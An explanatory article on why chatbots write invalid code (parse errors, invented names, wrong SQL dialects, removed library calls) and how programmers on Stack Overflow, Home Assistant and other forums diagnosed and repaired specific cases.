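# Invalid code from chatbots and how developers on programming forums detect and repair it

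## What counts as invalid code and why chatbots write it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, write computer code on request. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the code works, but some of it looks right and fails as soon as someone tries it. For example, the database may reject the query, the function may not exist, or the library may have dropped a method it had the year before. Programmers post such code on question-and-answer forums, mainly Stack Overflow, where other programmers look for the fault and post a repair.

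Invalid code is code that the target parser, compiler, interpreter or database rejects. Whether code is valid therefore depends on which product, and often which version, receives it. A query that runs on one database can fail on another, and a line of Python that worked in March can fail in April because someone upgraded a library. Code that runs but does not do what the user asked is valid by this definition, but its result is wrong. In one respect this is worse than a rejection, because no error message appears.

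### Where code fails

Code can fail during parsing, name lookup, type checking, or execution, or it can run and produce the wrong result. Parsing comes first. Before anything runs, the parser checks the text against the language's grammar, and any violation is a parse error. Strictly speaking, only code with a parse error is "syntactically invalid".

The open-source database PostgreSQL checks a query's grammar before it looks up the names in it. As PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage* explains, a lexer first splits the query into tokens (keywords, names, numbers), and the parser then matches the tokens to fixed grammar rules and builds a tree. Neither step looks up tables or functions. The transformation process then takes the tree and works out which tables, functions and operators the query refers to. The parser therefore accepts anything shaped like a function call, whether or not the function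 exists. This description comes from the manual of an old release, but Crunchy Data's *The Parser Stage*, a copy of the manual for version 17.1, also separates parsing from transformation.

Python's *Errors and Exceptions* makes a similar distinction between syntax errors, which the parser finds, and exceptions, which arise while grammatically correct code is running. The interpreter parses a whole file first but looks up each name only when execution reaches it, so a call to a nonexistent method can go unnoticed for months in a branch that rarely runs. Compilers for languages such as Java and Rust look up names and check types earlier, so they catch the same mistake before the program runs. Python programmers can get some of that protection from a static checker, which finds errors in code without running it.

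| Stage | What goes wrong | Message in PostgreSQL | Message in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Parse error | `syntax error at or near "ORDER"` | `SyntaxError: invalid syntax` |
| Name lookup | Nonexistent name, removed call | `function latest_rows(unknown, integer) does not exist` | `AttributeError: 'DataFrame' object has no attribute 'append'` |
| Type checking | Arguments of the wrong type | `function substr(integer, integer) does not exist` | `TypeError: can only concatenate str (not "int") to str` |
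| Execution | A value the operation cannot handle | `division by zero` | `ZeroDivisionError: division by zero` |
| Result | Wrong result | none | none |

The `substr` message can mislead anyone diagnosing a chatbot's query, because the function does exist. It extracts part of a text, and PostgreSQL's manual uses it to show what happens when someone passes a number instead. The hint that follows the error, printed in full in Crunchy Data's *Functions*, is "No function matches the given name and argument types." PostgreSQL identifies a function by its name and argument types together, so "does not exist" can mean an invented function or a real one called with the wrong arguments. Division by zero is a different kind of borderline case, because the system accepted the code and stopped at a value, and the same line may run on other data.

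### One query and its failures

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the latest five rows of a table of orders in PostgreSQL. This query does the job:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY created_at DESC LIMIT 5;
```

A small mistake can cause a parse error. `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5 ORDER BY created_at DESC;` contains the same words as a valid query, but the grammar in PostgreSQL's *LIMIT and OFFSET* puts `ORDER BY` before `LIMIT`, so the parser stops with `syntax error at or near "ORDER"`.

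A nonexistent name is a reference in the code to a function, method, class, field or package that does not exist. For example, `SELECT * FROM latest_rows('orders', 5);` parses because the grammar allows a function call in that position, but it fails at the next step because PostgreSQL has no `latest_rows` function. A chatbot that has never seen the user's tables can make the same kind of mistake with a column by writing `created_at` where the real column is `order_date`.

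Code can also be in the wrong dialect, meaning it is valid in a related language or product but not in the one asked about. Microsoft's SQL Server database limits rows with `TOP`, as Microsoft's *TOP (Transact-SQL)* documents, so `SELECT TOP 5 * FROM orders ORDER BY created_at DESC;` is correct there. AWS's *Top fetch for T-SQL*, part of a guide for moving databases from SQL Server to PostgreSQL, states that PostgreSQL does not support `TOP`. A writer on SQLServerCentral who was making that move tried nearly the same query. PostgreSQL rejected it, and the writer replaced `TOP 5` with `LIMIT 5` at the end.

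The error message does not help much, because `TOP` is not a keyword in PostgreSQL. The parser reads it as a column name and stops at the next token, so the error points to the `5`. Using `LIMIT` in SQL Server causes the same problem. In *Limit in SQL query not working*, a question on the forum of the software company MathWorks, a user sent `LIMIT 10` to SQL Server and got back "Incorrect syntax near '10'". The user noted that an earlier answer on the same forum had recommended `LIMIT`.

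With brackets, the query fails at a different stage. Microsoft's dialect also accepts `SELECT TOP (5) id FROM orders ORDER BY created_at DESC;`. PostgreSQL parses `TOP (5)` as a call to a function named `top` and `id` as a label for the output column, so the user sees `function top(integer) does not exist` instead of a syntax error. The chatbot appears to have invented a function, but it actually mixed up the dialects. "Wrong dialect" describes where the code came from, and the stage at which it fails depends on how the two grammars happen to differ.

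`SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5;` runs without an error and returns five rows, but according to PostgreSQL's documentation, the subset is unpredictable without `ORDER BY`. On a small test table, the rows may happen to be the right ones. The code is valid even when the result is wrong, so neither a parser nor a compiler will catch the mistake.

### Deprecated and removed calls

Code can become outdated when a library it uses changes. pandas, the standard Python library for tables of data, used to offer a method called `append` for combining tables, which it calls DataFrames. `df1.append(df2)` returned a new DataFrame with the rows of `df2` below those of `df1`. pandas' *What's new in 1.4.0* (January 22, 2022) announced that `append` was deprecated and recommended `pd.concat([df1, df2])` instead. A deprecated call still works, but the maintainers advise against using it and may remove it. Code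 that used `append` still produced the right table, but it also printed a warning, which a user quoted in *how to convert dataframe append to pandas concat* as beginning "FutureWarning: The frame.append method is deprecated".

A deprecated call is not invalid until the maintainers remove the method. It then becomes a removed call, which worked in an older version but fails in the installed one. pandas' *What's new in 2.0.0* (2023) records the removal of `DataFrame.append` on April 3, 2023. In *attributeerror dataframe object has no attribute append*, Venugopal asked on Stack Overflow why a notebook cell that used to run now failed, and a reply dated April 5, two days after the release, pointed to `concat`.

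`df1.append(df2)` is valid Python syntax in every version, but the lookup of `append` fails with an AttributeError. People still call this a syntax error. In May 2023 a Stack Overflow user, NeedsToKnow, reported "a syntax error" in *has the pandas append methods syntax changed* and then pasted the AttributeError. The error message included the suggestion "Did you mean: '_append'?", and the user found that `_append` worked. However, the leading underscore marks it as internal to pandas, so the maintainers can change it without notice. A commenter named mozway recommended `concat` or `loc` and explained that `append` had been removed because it was inefficient. NeedsToKnow was appending a dictionary, which has to be converted to a DataFrame before using `concat` because `concat` accepts only pandas objects.

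Libraries also remove arguments from functions they keep. The maintainers of Polars, a newer table library, dropped the `memory_map` argument from a function that reads files, and old code that uses it now stops with a TypeError about an unexpected keyword argument. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) announces the removal of much previously deprecated functionality and a new three-stage policy for future removals: first a DeprecationWarning, then a FutureWarning in the last minor version before a major release, then removal. Python hides DeprecationWarnings by default unless the call is in the script the user is running directly, so some programmers will get less notice than the users of `append` did.

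### Loose terms and a published taxonomy

PostgreSQL's error codes give some official support to NeedsToKnow's usage. PostgreSQL attaches a five-character code to every error, and the list that Fujitsu reproduces from the manual puts the codes for a syntax error, an undefined function and an undefined table in one class, "syntax error or access rule violation". A person or study that reports "syntax errors" in SQL may therefore mean parse errors alone or the whole class.

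In *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers published mainly after 2023 and sorted faulty model-written code, which they call hallucinations, into four groups by the error a user can observe. Syntactic hallucinations break the language's grammar or stop before the code is complete. Runtime execution hallucinations parse but crash because they misuse a library or refer to something undefined. Functional correctness hallucinations run but give a wrong result. The fourth group, code quality, covers security holes, wasted memory and dead code. Invalid code corresponds roughly to the first two groups.

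Lee and colleagues file nonexistent names under runtime errors, which is right for Python but not for Java, where the compiler rejects them before the program runs. The literature they drew on also leans toward Python, and four of the seven benchmarks they compare test only that language. They use "hallucination" much more broadly than most people do, to cover ordinary logic slips as well as invented functions, so readers can't infer much about invalid code from a "hallucination rate" in this literature unless they know which groups of errors it includes.

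### Why language models write invalid code

Chatbots write invalid code partly because of how language models work. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. No step checks the code against PostgreSQL's grammar or pandas' list of methods. The process also always produces a next token, so the model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible names. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025) describes the process as retrieving relevant code patterns and assembling fragments. This is misleading, because a program that only reassembled stored fragments could hardly produce a function that nobody had ever written.

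Developers can add the missing grammar check with SynCode, which Lee and colleagues describe. It restricts the model at each step to tokens that the target language's grammar permits. This would have blocked `LIMIT 5 ORDER BY` but not `latest_rows('orders', 5)`, because a grammar doesn't specify which functions exist.

A plain chatbot also does not run the code it writes. PostgreSQL would have rejected `SELECT TOP 5` within milliseconds, but the error message goes to the user, who may not paste it into the next prompt. Coding agents that run their own code receive the message before the user does. It is unclear how much that alone would help. In one experiment that Lee and colleagues summarise, ChatGPT repaired between 20% and 60% of its faulty code after feedback, but some of the feedback was only a statement that the code had problems, so the range does not show how much a real error message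 helps.

Missing information is the best-supported explanation for which mistakes models make. The developers of the tool De-Hallucinator had a model complete five functions from each of ten open-source projects. Lee and colleagues report that 44% of the completions used some project function or class incorrectly. The model had no access to most of the project, and it had little chance of guessing the names in it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the project for related code and added it to the prompt, errors fell across six models, as one would expect if missing information were a cause. The drop was modest, so either the search often fetched the wrong code or other causes also contributed.

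Most of the remaining explanations are conjecture. Lee and colleagues compiled their list of potential causes from other papers. One is that public code and documentation mix old and new versions of a library, and models reproduce the old ones. This is plausible for the pandas `append` method, which text written before January 2022 treats as the normal way to add rows. But Python's own lists also have an `append` method, and a model that had never read a page about pandas might produce `df.append` by analogy. Either cause would produce the same line of code, so the code alone does not show which was responsible. Invented names in general pose the same problem. Many resemble real names in neighbouring libraries, which suggests analogy, but resemblance is weak evidence of how a name arose.

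The case for dialect mixing is a little stronger. SQL dialects share most of their vocabulary, and a prompt that does not name the database leaves the dialect unclear. Huynh and Lin cite a study of models translating programs between languages in which 30.5% of the errors came from mismatches between the source and target languages. The source code was in the prompt, so the study shows that nearby text can leak into the output, but not whether mixed training text has the same effect. People do make the same mistakes in public posts, though. On a PostgreSQL mailing list, someone asked whether `SELECT TOP 10` could work, and Conway (2001) replied in *Re: Query* with a link to the `LIMIT` clause.

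Another possible cause is that the language is little used. Lee and colleagues cite work holding that a narrow range of training data limits what a model can do, and a language with few public examples presumably gives a model less to learn from. But a rare language may also have an unusual grammar or poor documentation, and a high error rate alone would not show which of these factors was responsible. Other entries on the list are not really causes. Poor benchmarks, for instance, may let a weak model reach the public, but they do not introduce errors into its queries.

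### How a question-and-answer forum works

On Stack Overflow, a user posts a question with a title, a description and subject tags, usually with the failing code and the error message. Other registered users can post answers. Users can also leave short comments below the question and each answer to ask for details or point out mistakes. A person who answers or comments is a respondent. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and the votes help decide which answers appear first. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which means only that it satisfied the asker, on their own system, at that time. For example, an answer that used `df.append` could have been rightly accepted in 2021, when the method still worked. If an older thread already covers the problem, users can close the question as a duplicate and link to that thread.

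Authors can delete their own posts, with some restrictions, and moderators and experienced users can delete other people's. Ordinary readers can no longer see a deleted answer or the comments under it, including any that explained why a function in a chatbot's code did not exist.

Respondents rely on what the asker posts, which can be incomplete or wrong. In the 2001 mailing-list exchange, the error message referred to a "2" that wasn't in the posted query, so the asker had probably run something slightly different. Corrections can also appear outside the answers. Venugopal's question has no answers, and the advice to use `concat` is in a comment, so a count of answers would miss it. An error message also doesn't show who wrote the code. Venugopal's code came from an old notebook, but a chatbot's suggestion to call `df1.append(df2)` would have produced the same AttributeError, and a respondent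 may have no way of knowing a chatbot was involved unless the asker mentions it.

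## Forum threads in which people corrected a chatbot's code

### An invented method in Google Apps Script

Google Apps Script is a form of JavaScript for automating Google's office programs. In December 2022 a Stack Overflow user wanted an Apps Script program to read an API token, in effect a password for another service, from Google Cloud's Secret Manager instead of keeping it in the code. One answer, which another user attributed to ChatGPT, recommended these two lines:

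```javascript
var secret = SecretManager.getSecret('my-api-token');
var apiToken = secret.getValue();
```

One forum answer used a `SecretManager` object and a `getSecret` method that Apps Script does not have. The answer later disappeared from public view, but a user who attributed it to ChatGPT had copied it into a question about why chatbots invent functions. That user pointed out that the method did not exist and that the answer's documentation links were dead. Anyone can check a link without knowing Apps Script. Documentation sometimes moves, so a dead link is weak evidence by itself, but here the missing page was supposed to be the reference for the class in question.

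The invented name `SecretManager.getSecret` is plausible because it follows much the same pattern as a real one. Apps Script has a built-in `PropertiesService` for stored settings, with a method called `getProperty`.

The answer also had a longer version with the call inside a `try...catch` block, which logs an error instead of stopping the program. This makes the fault harder to diagnose. According to the answer, the call would throw an error if the secret did not exist or the user lacked permission. JavaScript also throws an error when `SecretManager` is undefined, and the block catches that too, so the program continues without a token. In the log, "SecretManager is not defined" comes after "Error getting secret", and a reader who has just learned about permissions may check them first.

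Working code for this task was already public. On April 1, 2022, maarofi (2022), in *Retrieve the Secret Value form Google Cloud Secret Manager using Apps Script*, asked a Google Groups forum about the same problem. maarofi had put the secret's name in the query string of a web request and got a 404 error. Later that day maarofi reported having solved it, and posted the solution on May 12, after another user asked for it. The program sends an ordinary web request to Secret Manager with `UrlFetchApp` and identifies itself with a token from `ScriptApp.getOAuthToken()`. Poehnelt, in *Secure Secrets in Google Apps Script*, gives a complete function along the same lines. Its core looks like this, where `endpoint` is the web address of one version of one secret:

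```javascript
const reply = UrlFetchApp.fetch(endpoint, {
  headers: { Authorization: 'Bearer ' + ScriptApp.getOAuthToken() }
});
const data = JSON.parse(reply.getContentText()).payload.data;
const token = Utilities.newBlob(Utilities.base64Decode(data)).getDataAsString();
```

The last line is needed because Secret Manager returns secrets in base64, a text encoding. The user must also enable the Secret Manager API, have permission to read the secret, and list the right access scope in the script's manifest file. The two lines in the ChatGPT answer look nothing like this, and correcting their spelling would not have produced the working code.

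### Queries for Db2, Jira and DBpedia

On March 18, 2026, Dan Bale asked a mailing list for IBM i programmers whether anyone still used Microsoft Copilot to write SQL. IBM i is an operating system for business servers, and its database is Db2 for i. Bale had forgotten to begin the chat with his usual instruction, "IBM i DB2 SQL only", and Copilot had gone badly off course. Quigley (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot and IBM i DB2 SQL*, quotes a reply from Daniel Gross, who had similar trouble with IBM's own coding assistant, Bob. A few days earlier, Bob had used a function that does not exist on Db2 for i. It had also maintained that Db2 accepts columns in the `SELECT` list that are neither in the `GROUP BY` clause nor inside an aggregate function such as `SUM`. Gross did not post the query, but this one has the same fault:

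```sql
SELECT customer_id, order_date, SUM(total)
FROM orders
GROUP BY customer_id;
```

The query is meant to return one row per customer, but a customer can have orders on many dates, and the query does not specify which date to print, so Db2 rejects it. Gross knew that some other SQL engines allow the pattern and tentatively suggested that PostgreSQL was one. PostgreSQL allows it only when the grouped column determines the others, as a primary key does. SQLite allows it and picks a date from the group. Gross's diagnosis that the query used the wrong dialect was therefore sound, though PostgreSQL was not the best example.

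A programmer could repair the query above by writing `MAX(order_date)`, which returns each customer's latest date, or by adding `order_date` to the `GROUP BY` clause, which returns a row for each customer and date. Db2 accepts both, so the programmer has to know which result the query is meant to return. Gross had to tell Bob twice that it was wrong before it tried to correct itself, and it never found a substitute for the invented function. Gross didn't tell the list which function it was, so other members couldn't suggest a substitute either.

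Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work, has its own query language, JQL, and a feature that turns plain-language questions into JQL. Cardoso (2024), in *Jira JQL and AI*, tried it and found that a request for "support items" produced `issueType = "Support"`, although the site had no such issue type. It did have a project called "My Support". On June 3, 2025, Heidi Hendry added a case in a comment. She had asked which work items in a project were linked to a finished one, and received this:

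```text
project = "ABCDE" and issueFunction in linkedIssuesOf("status = Done") order by created DESC
```

Jira returned the error "Field 'issueFunction' does not exist or you do not have permission to view ..." Like PostgreSQL's "function does not exist", this error can have more than one cause, and a user could lose time asking an administrator for access. Hendry believed, correctly, that `issueFunction` came from a plugin. It is supplied by ScriptRunner, an add-on that extends JQL. The query could run on a Jira server with that add-on, so the chatbot used the wrong dialect rather than inventing a name. No one posted a replacement query.

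A query can also pass a check and still be wrong. In January 2023 a user named Xavier asked ChatGPT to write a query that would return the names of all French cities with more than 10,000 inhabitants from DBpedia, a public database of facts taken from Wikipedia. ChatGPT wrote it in SPARQL, a query language for such data. Xavier posted the query to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, where Paola Di Maio ran it through an online validator, and it passed.

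Xavier had asked for names, however, and the query selects `?city`, which in DBpedia is an identifier in the form of a web address. The following version returns names:

```sparql
SELECT ?name
WHERE {
  ?city a dbo:City ;
        rdfs:label ?name ;
        dbo:country dbr:France ;
        dbo:populationTotal ?population .
  FILTER (?population > 10000 && lang(?name) = "en")
}
```

The difference is small here, since most readers can pick the name out of the address. But a SPARQL validator checks only grammar, and SPARQL, unusually, accepts names that don't exist. If a query uses a property that DBpedia does not have, the database wrongly returns an empty table instead of an error. PostgreSQL would reject a similar mistake as a nonexistent column.

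Glaser (2023) doubted that the example showed much even about grammar. He searched the web for the query and found many similar ones, because people demonstrating SPARQL tend to choose questions like this one. He wanted tests on a much wider range of questions, including some with no published query to copy. A few days earlier, Patrick Logan had asked what would give a non-programmer confidence in generated SPARQL. He wondered whether anyone had mechanically translated such queries back into plain language to compare them with the original request. For Xavier's query, that comparison could have exposed the difference between "cities" and "names of cities".

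### Home Assistant's YAML and templates

Home Assistant is an open-source program that controls lights, heating and other household devices. Users can write its automations in YAML, a text format for nested settings, and include templates, which are short expressions in curly brackets that Home Assistant evaluates as it runs. The template language is based on Jinja2, a template engine for Python. Chatbots can therefore confuse it with several well-documented languages, and members of the Home Assistant forum have been posting the resulting mistakes since ChatGPT's early days.

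In *Writing YAML with AI*, a newcomer shared examples written by ChatGPT. A respondent noticed that one of them used a "weekday" condition, which Home Assistant does not have, and warned that it would fail the program's configuration check. In Home Assistant, `weekday` is a setting within the time condition that limits an automation to certain days, but ChatGPT had made it a separate condition.

The newcomer then tried to reproduce the error and got different ones. ChatGPT put a list of days in the trigger, where Home Assistant does not accept it. When the newcomer wrote that this didn't work, ChatGPT recommended a linting tool (a static checker) and, failing that, a forum. A later attempt moved `weekday` under a time condition, which was right, but labelled the condition with the wrong key. Nobody posted a finished version. The newcomer apparently wanted the living-room lights to come on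 an hour before sunset, except on Tuesdays and Fridays, if Martin was at home. In current syntax that is:

```yaml
triggers:
  - trigger: sun
    event: sunset
    offset: "-01:00:00"
conditions:
  - condition: time
    weekday: [mon, wed, thu, sat, sun]
  - condition: state
    entity_id: person.martin
    state: home
actions:
  - action: light.turn_on
    target:
      entity_id: light.livingroom_lights
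```

All three attempts also required Martin's state to be `not_away`. In Home Assistant, a person's state is `home`, `not_home` or the name of a zone, never `not_away`. The configuration check accepts any text there, so it would not have caught this mistake, and the lights would never have come on even if someone had fixed the other errors.

A misplaced `!input` caused trouble in December 2024. Home Assistant users can share blueprints, which are automations with blanks for other people to fill in, and `!input threshold` inserts the value of a blank called `threshold`. zer02pi had a blueprint from ChatGPT that did not work. Sir_Goodenough (2024) suspected an `!input` inside a template. Home Assistant understands that tag in most of the file, but it hands the text between the curly brackets to the Jinja engine, which looks for a variable and has never heard of `!input`. The remedy is to copy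 the input into a variable first. Since zer02pi needed the value in a trigger, it had to be one of the special variables available to triggers:

```yaml
trigger_variables:
  threshold: !input threshold
triggers:
  - trigger: template
    value_template: "{{ states('sensor.power') | float(0) > threshold }}"
```

Sir_Goodenough also wrote that ChatGPT "is not trained for the language of Home Assistant". That is probably too strong, since ChatGPT gets much of the vocabulary right. *Problem?*, a guide in the forum's community cookbook, gives a more plausible explanation: pages about Home Assistant are a tiny part of the training text, and correct pages are an even smaller part.

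One user had ChatGPT write a Home Assistant template to extract a date from an electricity company's email. The template searched the text with `regex_search` and, if that succeeded, read the date with `date_match.group(0)`. This follows Python, where a successful search returns an object that contains the matching text. Home Assistant's `regex_search` returns only true or false, and `true` has no `group` method. The template prints "No date found in email" when there is no date, so it appears to work until an email contains one and causes the error. Another Home Assistant filter, `regex_findall_index`, returns the matching text itself.

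In early 2026 a respondent in *Using Claude Code to manage your Home Assistant config is pretty amazing* described the same confusion as one of the two main problems with AI-written configuration. Models know Python and Jinja2 very well, the respondent wrote, and so use `append` and `update` in templates, where Home Assistant's restricted version of Jinja does not allow them. The respondent's other example was `namespace`. A variable that a template sets inside a loop loses its new value when the loop ends, unless it belongs to a namespace. A template that adds up 1, 2 and 3 with a plain variable prints 0, and this version prints 6:

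```jinja
{% set ns = namespace(total=0) %}
{% for x in [1, 2, 3] %}{% set ns.total = ns.total + x %}{% endfor %}
{{ ns.total }}
```

The two mistakes have the same origin, but `append` stops with an error and the missing namespace gives a wrong result, which a user who checks only for errors will miss.

AI-written sensors also tend to use an outdated format. In *Prompts used when asking AI to code yaml for you?*, a respondent noticed that a user's new sensors used the legacy template platform. The sensors still worked, but the old format would get no new features, such as the setting that lets Home Assistant keep long-term statistics. Early in 2026, respondents in *HA OpenCode* expected Home Assistant to drop the format within about six months. It was then deprecated but not yet removed, like pandas' `append` in 2022.

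### A call that OpenAI had removed

OpenAI publishes a Python library for using its models from other programs. Before version 1.0, released in November 2023, programmers requested a reply with `openai.ChatCompletion.create()`. In August 2024 a user started the thread *Issue with openai.ChatCompletion.create() in Latest OpenAI Python Library* on OpenAI's forum and posted a program for a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The program stopped with the error `APIRemovedInV1` and a message that the call was "no longer supported in openai>=1.0.0".

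The user had reinstalled the library several times and built a clean environment for it. That could not have helped, because every reinstallation fetched the latest version, 1.42.0, and the call was missing precisely because the library was new. The first respondent suggested `openai.chat.completions.create()`. The user reported that this failed as well and pasted the error:

```text
AttributeError: module 'openai' has no attribute 'chat_completions'. Did you mean: 'ChatCompletion'?
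```

The user had typed an underscore where the respondent had written a dot. Another respondent spotted the mistake, which would have been difficult without the exact error message, because the user had said only that the suggested method did not work. Python's hint made things worse because it proposes the most similar name it can find in the library, which here was the removed call the user had started with.

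The user then said that the version with dots failed too. A third respondent posted a five-line program that used it, along with the reply it had received from the model. The same post gave a way to print the version of the library that Python was actually loading, and recommended creating a client object first, as in this example:

```python
from openai import Client

ai = Client()
question = [{"role": "user", "content": "Name a prime number."}]
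reply = ai.chat.completions.create(messages=question, model="gpt-4o")
print(reply.choices[0].message.content)
```

The respondent pointed out that the new library also returns its reply in a new format. The last line of the original program read the text with `message['content']`, which treats the message as a dictionary. In the new library the message is an object, so anyone who changed only the call would then get a TypeError from that line.

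The user never said where the code came from, and the respondent assumed it was from an old tutorial. A later poster had the same problem with code written by ChatGPT, and found it "double-hilarious" that OpenAI's chatbot got OpenAI's library wrong. Switching to the client call solved the problem. In *ChatGPT should know how to use the OpenAI API!*, another user posted a ChatGPT script with the same removed call and described the problem as persistent.

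The library's error messages also include suggested fixes. In *How to Fix Python Code Accessing openai.Completion that is No Longer Supported*, a user pasted one with two options, which were to run `openai migrate`, which rewrites old code automatically, or to install the old version with `pip install openai==0.28`. Installing the old version makes the code valid again without edits, but that version lacks everything OpenAI has added since. The Raspberry Pi user had tried `openai migrate` without success.

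A respondent in *O1-preview understands only outdated OpenAI API?* reported that newer models replaced correct calls with old ones even when the prompt contained the new documentation. The respondent suspected that OpenAI had trained its models heavily on `ChatCompletion` to stop them from using an even older format, and that the models were now stuck on `ChatCompletion`. Whether or not this is right, a practical workaround is to put the code that calls OpenAI's library into its own functions and keep those out of the files that the model edits.

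### What exposed each fault

| Code | Fault | What exposed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SecretManager.getSecret` | Nonexistent name | Dead documentation links | Web request with `UrlFetchApp` |
| Ungrouped column in Db2 | Wrong dialect | Knowledge of other SQL engines | None posted |
| `issueFunction` in JQL | Wrong dialect | Error message, then recognition of plugin syntax | None posted |
| "Weekday" condition | Nonexistent name | Knowledge of Home Assistant's conditions | Time condition |
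| `!input` in a template | Wrong dialect | Knowledge of which program reads the text | Copy the input into a variable |
| Legacy template sensors | Deprecated format | Recognition of the old format | Newer template format |
| `openai.ChatCompletion.create` | Removed call | Error message with a version number | Client call |
| `openai.chat_completions` | Nonexistent name | Exact error message | Dots for the underscore |
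| `SELECT ?city` in SPARQL | Wrong result | The validator did not catch it | Select the label |

People often found errors by recognizing misplaced code. Gross, Hendry and Sir_Goodenough each saw that a piece of code belonged somewhere else and could tell roughly where. This is fast and needs no access to the asker's system, but it depends on who happens to read the thread. Experienced people can also be wrong. The cookbook guide has an instruction for chatbots not to use `microsecond` in `now().replace()`, because Home Assistant supposedly accepts only hours, minutes and seconds there. That looks mistaken, since `now()` returns an ordinary Python datetime object, whose `replace` method accepts microseconds.

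Finding `regex_findall_index` in Home Assistant's manual proves that it exists, but a name that isn't there may still be valid, because the manual may be incomplete or the name may belong to Python or an add-on. A name's absence from a well-kept manual is still a good reason to suspect it, and that suspicion was correct for `SecretManager`. Searching the documentation is much easier when the chatbot has supplied a link.

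Running the code, or just part of it, settles most such questions. The OpenAI respondent's five lines left out the user's loop and the old way of reading the reply. If they had raised the same AttributeError on the user's machine, the likely cause would have been the installed library, not the rest of the program. Home Assistant's *Debugging templates* recommends the built-in template editor, which shows a template's result as the user types. Pasting `{{ now().replace(microsecond=0) }}` into it would test the guide's rule in a few seconds. The editor also displays each result's type, so the electricity user would have seen that `regex_search` returned a boolean (true or false), not a date.

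According to Home Assistant's *Troubleshooting template errors*, variables that come from a trigger do not exist in the template editor, so a correct template can fail there unless the user defines them by hand. A faulty template can also pass, because an undefined variable may cause no error until the template does something further with it, such as adding 1.

An exact error message and a version number take almost no effort to include, and they led to the fix in the OpenAI thread. Hendry's post was also easy to diagnose because it contained her question, the generated query and Jira's reply. Gross's account had none of these, understandably, since he was warning a colleague and not asking for help. People also commonly paste the error message back into the chatbot.

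Several of the working repairs replaced the whole approach, not just the faulty name. Correcting the name `SecretManager.getSecret` would not have helped, because Google never provided a shortcut of that kind. The `!input` template needed a variable, and the OpenAI program needed a different way of reading the reply. Changing one line is enough when the chatbot's design was right but a detail was wrong, as with the "weekday" condition. To choose between changing a line and replacing the approach, a respondent has to understand what the asker wants, which takes longer than finding the fault.

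In *Tips how to get working code from chatGPT*, Stefan told the Arduino forum, where hobbyists program small circuit boards, that ChatGPT often picked a library or an interface that did not match the user's hardware. One person replied that they stop reading when someone asks for help to "fix" ChatGPT code, and another agreed. Because some readers skip such requests, the threads that contain a diagnosis probably over-represent well-described and interesting cases.

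### Problems with GitHub Copilot

Single threads don't show how common such requests are. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming*, more systematically studied problems with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code inside a programmer's editor. On June 18, 2023, they collected closed issues and answered discussions from GitHub and answered posts from Stack Overflow. After removing irrelevant ones, such as those about aircraft co-pilots, they had 473 issues, 706 discussions and 142 posts. They found 1,355 problems in these and sorted them by type. They recorded a cause or solution only if the person with the problem or the Copilot team had confirmed it.

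Operating failures, such as being unable to log in or start Copilot, made up 57.5% of the problems, and conflicts with editors, plugins and keyboards another 15.6%. Only 4.4% concerned the content of suggestions. Invalid syntax was one of seven types of content problem. The three most common types had 25, 12 and 8 cases, so invalid syntax had at most eight, or about 0.6% of all problems. In one such case, a user complained that Copilot left out curly brackets. Some of the eight cases of "suggestions with bugs" may also have been invalid code in the broader sense, because that type includes crashes.

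Copilot may have written invalid code more often than Zhou and colleagues' count indicates. They counted a problem once even if several users reported it, and they suggest that people are less inclined to report bad suggestions than trouble with the product. That seems likely, since a user who cannot log in has to ask for help but can fix a missing bracket alone.

Zhou and colleagues found confirmed solutions for 36.7% of all problems, but no confirmed solutions or causes for invalid syntax. A few solutions may be in other categories. They describe a Stack Overflow user whose Copilot was "not adding closing brackets" and who fixed this by changing a settings file. They must have put that case in another category, since they list no solutions for invalid syntax. Two users with nearly the same symptom could therefore end up in different categories. In the bracket case, at least, the fault lay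 in how Copilot was set up, not in the model's ability to write valid syntax.

### Configuration that works first time

By late 2025, Home Assistant's forum also had many reports of success. In *Prompts used when asking AI to code yaml for you?*, one user wrote that every script, automation and template ChatGPT 5 Thinking had produced over a month worked on the first try. Another user got good results by giving ChatGPT the version numbers of the installed software and a list of every device and sensor in the house. That removes two common sources of invalid code, outdated syntax and guessed names. Later in the thread, a user reported that ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Claude 4.5 no longer needed such prompts.

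Other users reported worse results in the same months. Angell (2025), in *Using ChatGPT for yaml Generation*, had about 30 automations for a solar power system, some of them up to 500 lines long. ChatGPT wrote new code well but occasionally guessed the names of sensors. When asked for a small change, it tended to regenerate the whole block and drop parts of the logic. The result could be valid YAML that no longer did everything the earlier version did. A user in the Claude Code thread, who relied on free versions, found DeepSeek the least error-prone and ChatGPT poor at anything over 1,000 lines. These people used different models on tasks of very different sizes, so their reports need not conflict.

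The reports from 2026 often involve coding agents, which can read and act on the user's files. The user who started the Claude Code thread asked the agent to find a newly installed light and add it to the right automations, and it did. It had tools for looking up devices in the running system, so it didn't have to guess their names. In *AI is scarily good at writing YAML\JINJA*, someone described writing 500-line dashboards in minutes with Claude. Better models surely account for part of the improvement, and access to the real names, logs and error messages must account for some of it too, but the threads don't show how much each contributed.

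A former assembly-language programmer opened the thread *AI is scarily good at writing YAML\JINJA* after finishing a large upgrade, which ran smoothly even though the programmer no longer understood about 60% of it. One respondent asked to see a sample and was almost certain that it would contain legacy configuration, which would work only until Home Assistant removed support for it. The programmer answered that the tools seemed up to date and had not yet produced any deprecated code. Both could be right about different tools, but a user who has stopped reading the code is less likely to notice a deprecated format, or a condition like `not_away` that is never true.

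In the *HA OpenCode* thread, a developer had built an add-on that connected a coding agent to Home Assistant. Another member asked how it would avoid deprecated functions and code from Ansible, a server-management tool that also uses Jinja2. The developer added tools that fetch the current documentation, look up breaking changes and check for old syntax. A respondent who works with AI professionally was unconvinced, and argued that models would not improve at Home Assistant until someone made a benchmark for it that their makers could compete on. The developer had seen none of these errors in testing, but withdrew the link to the add-on.

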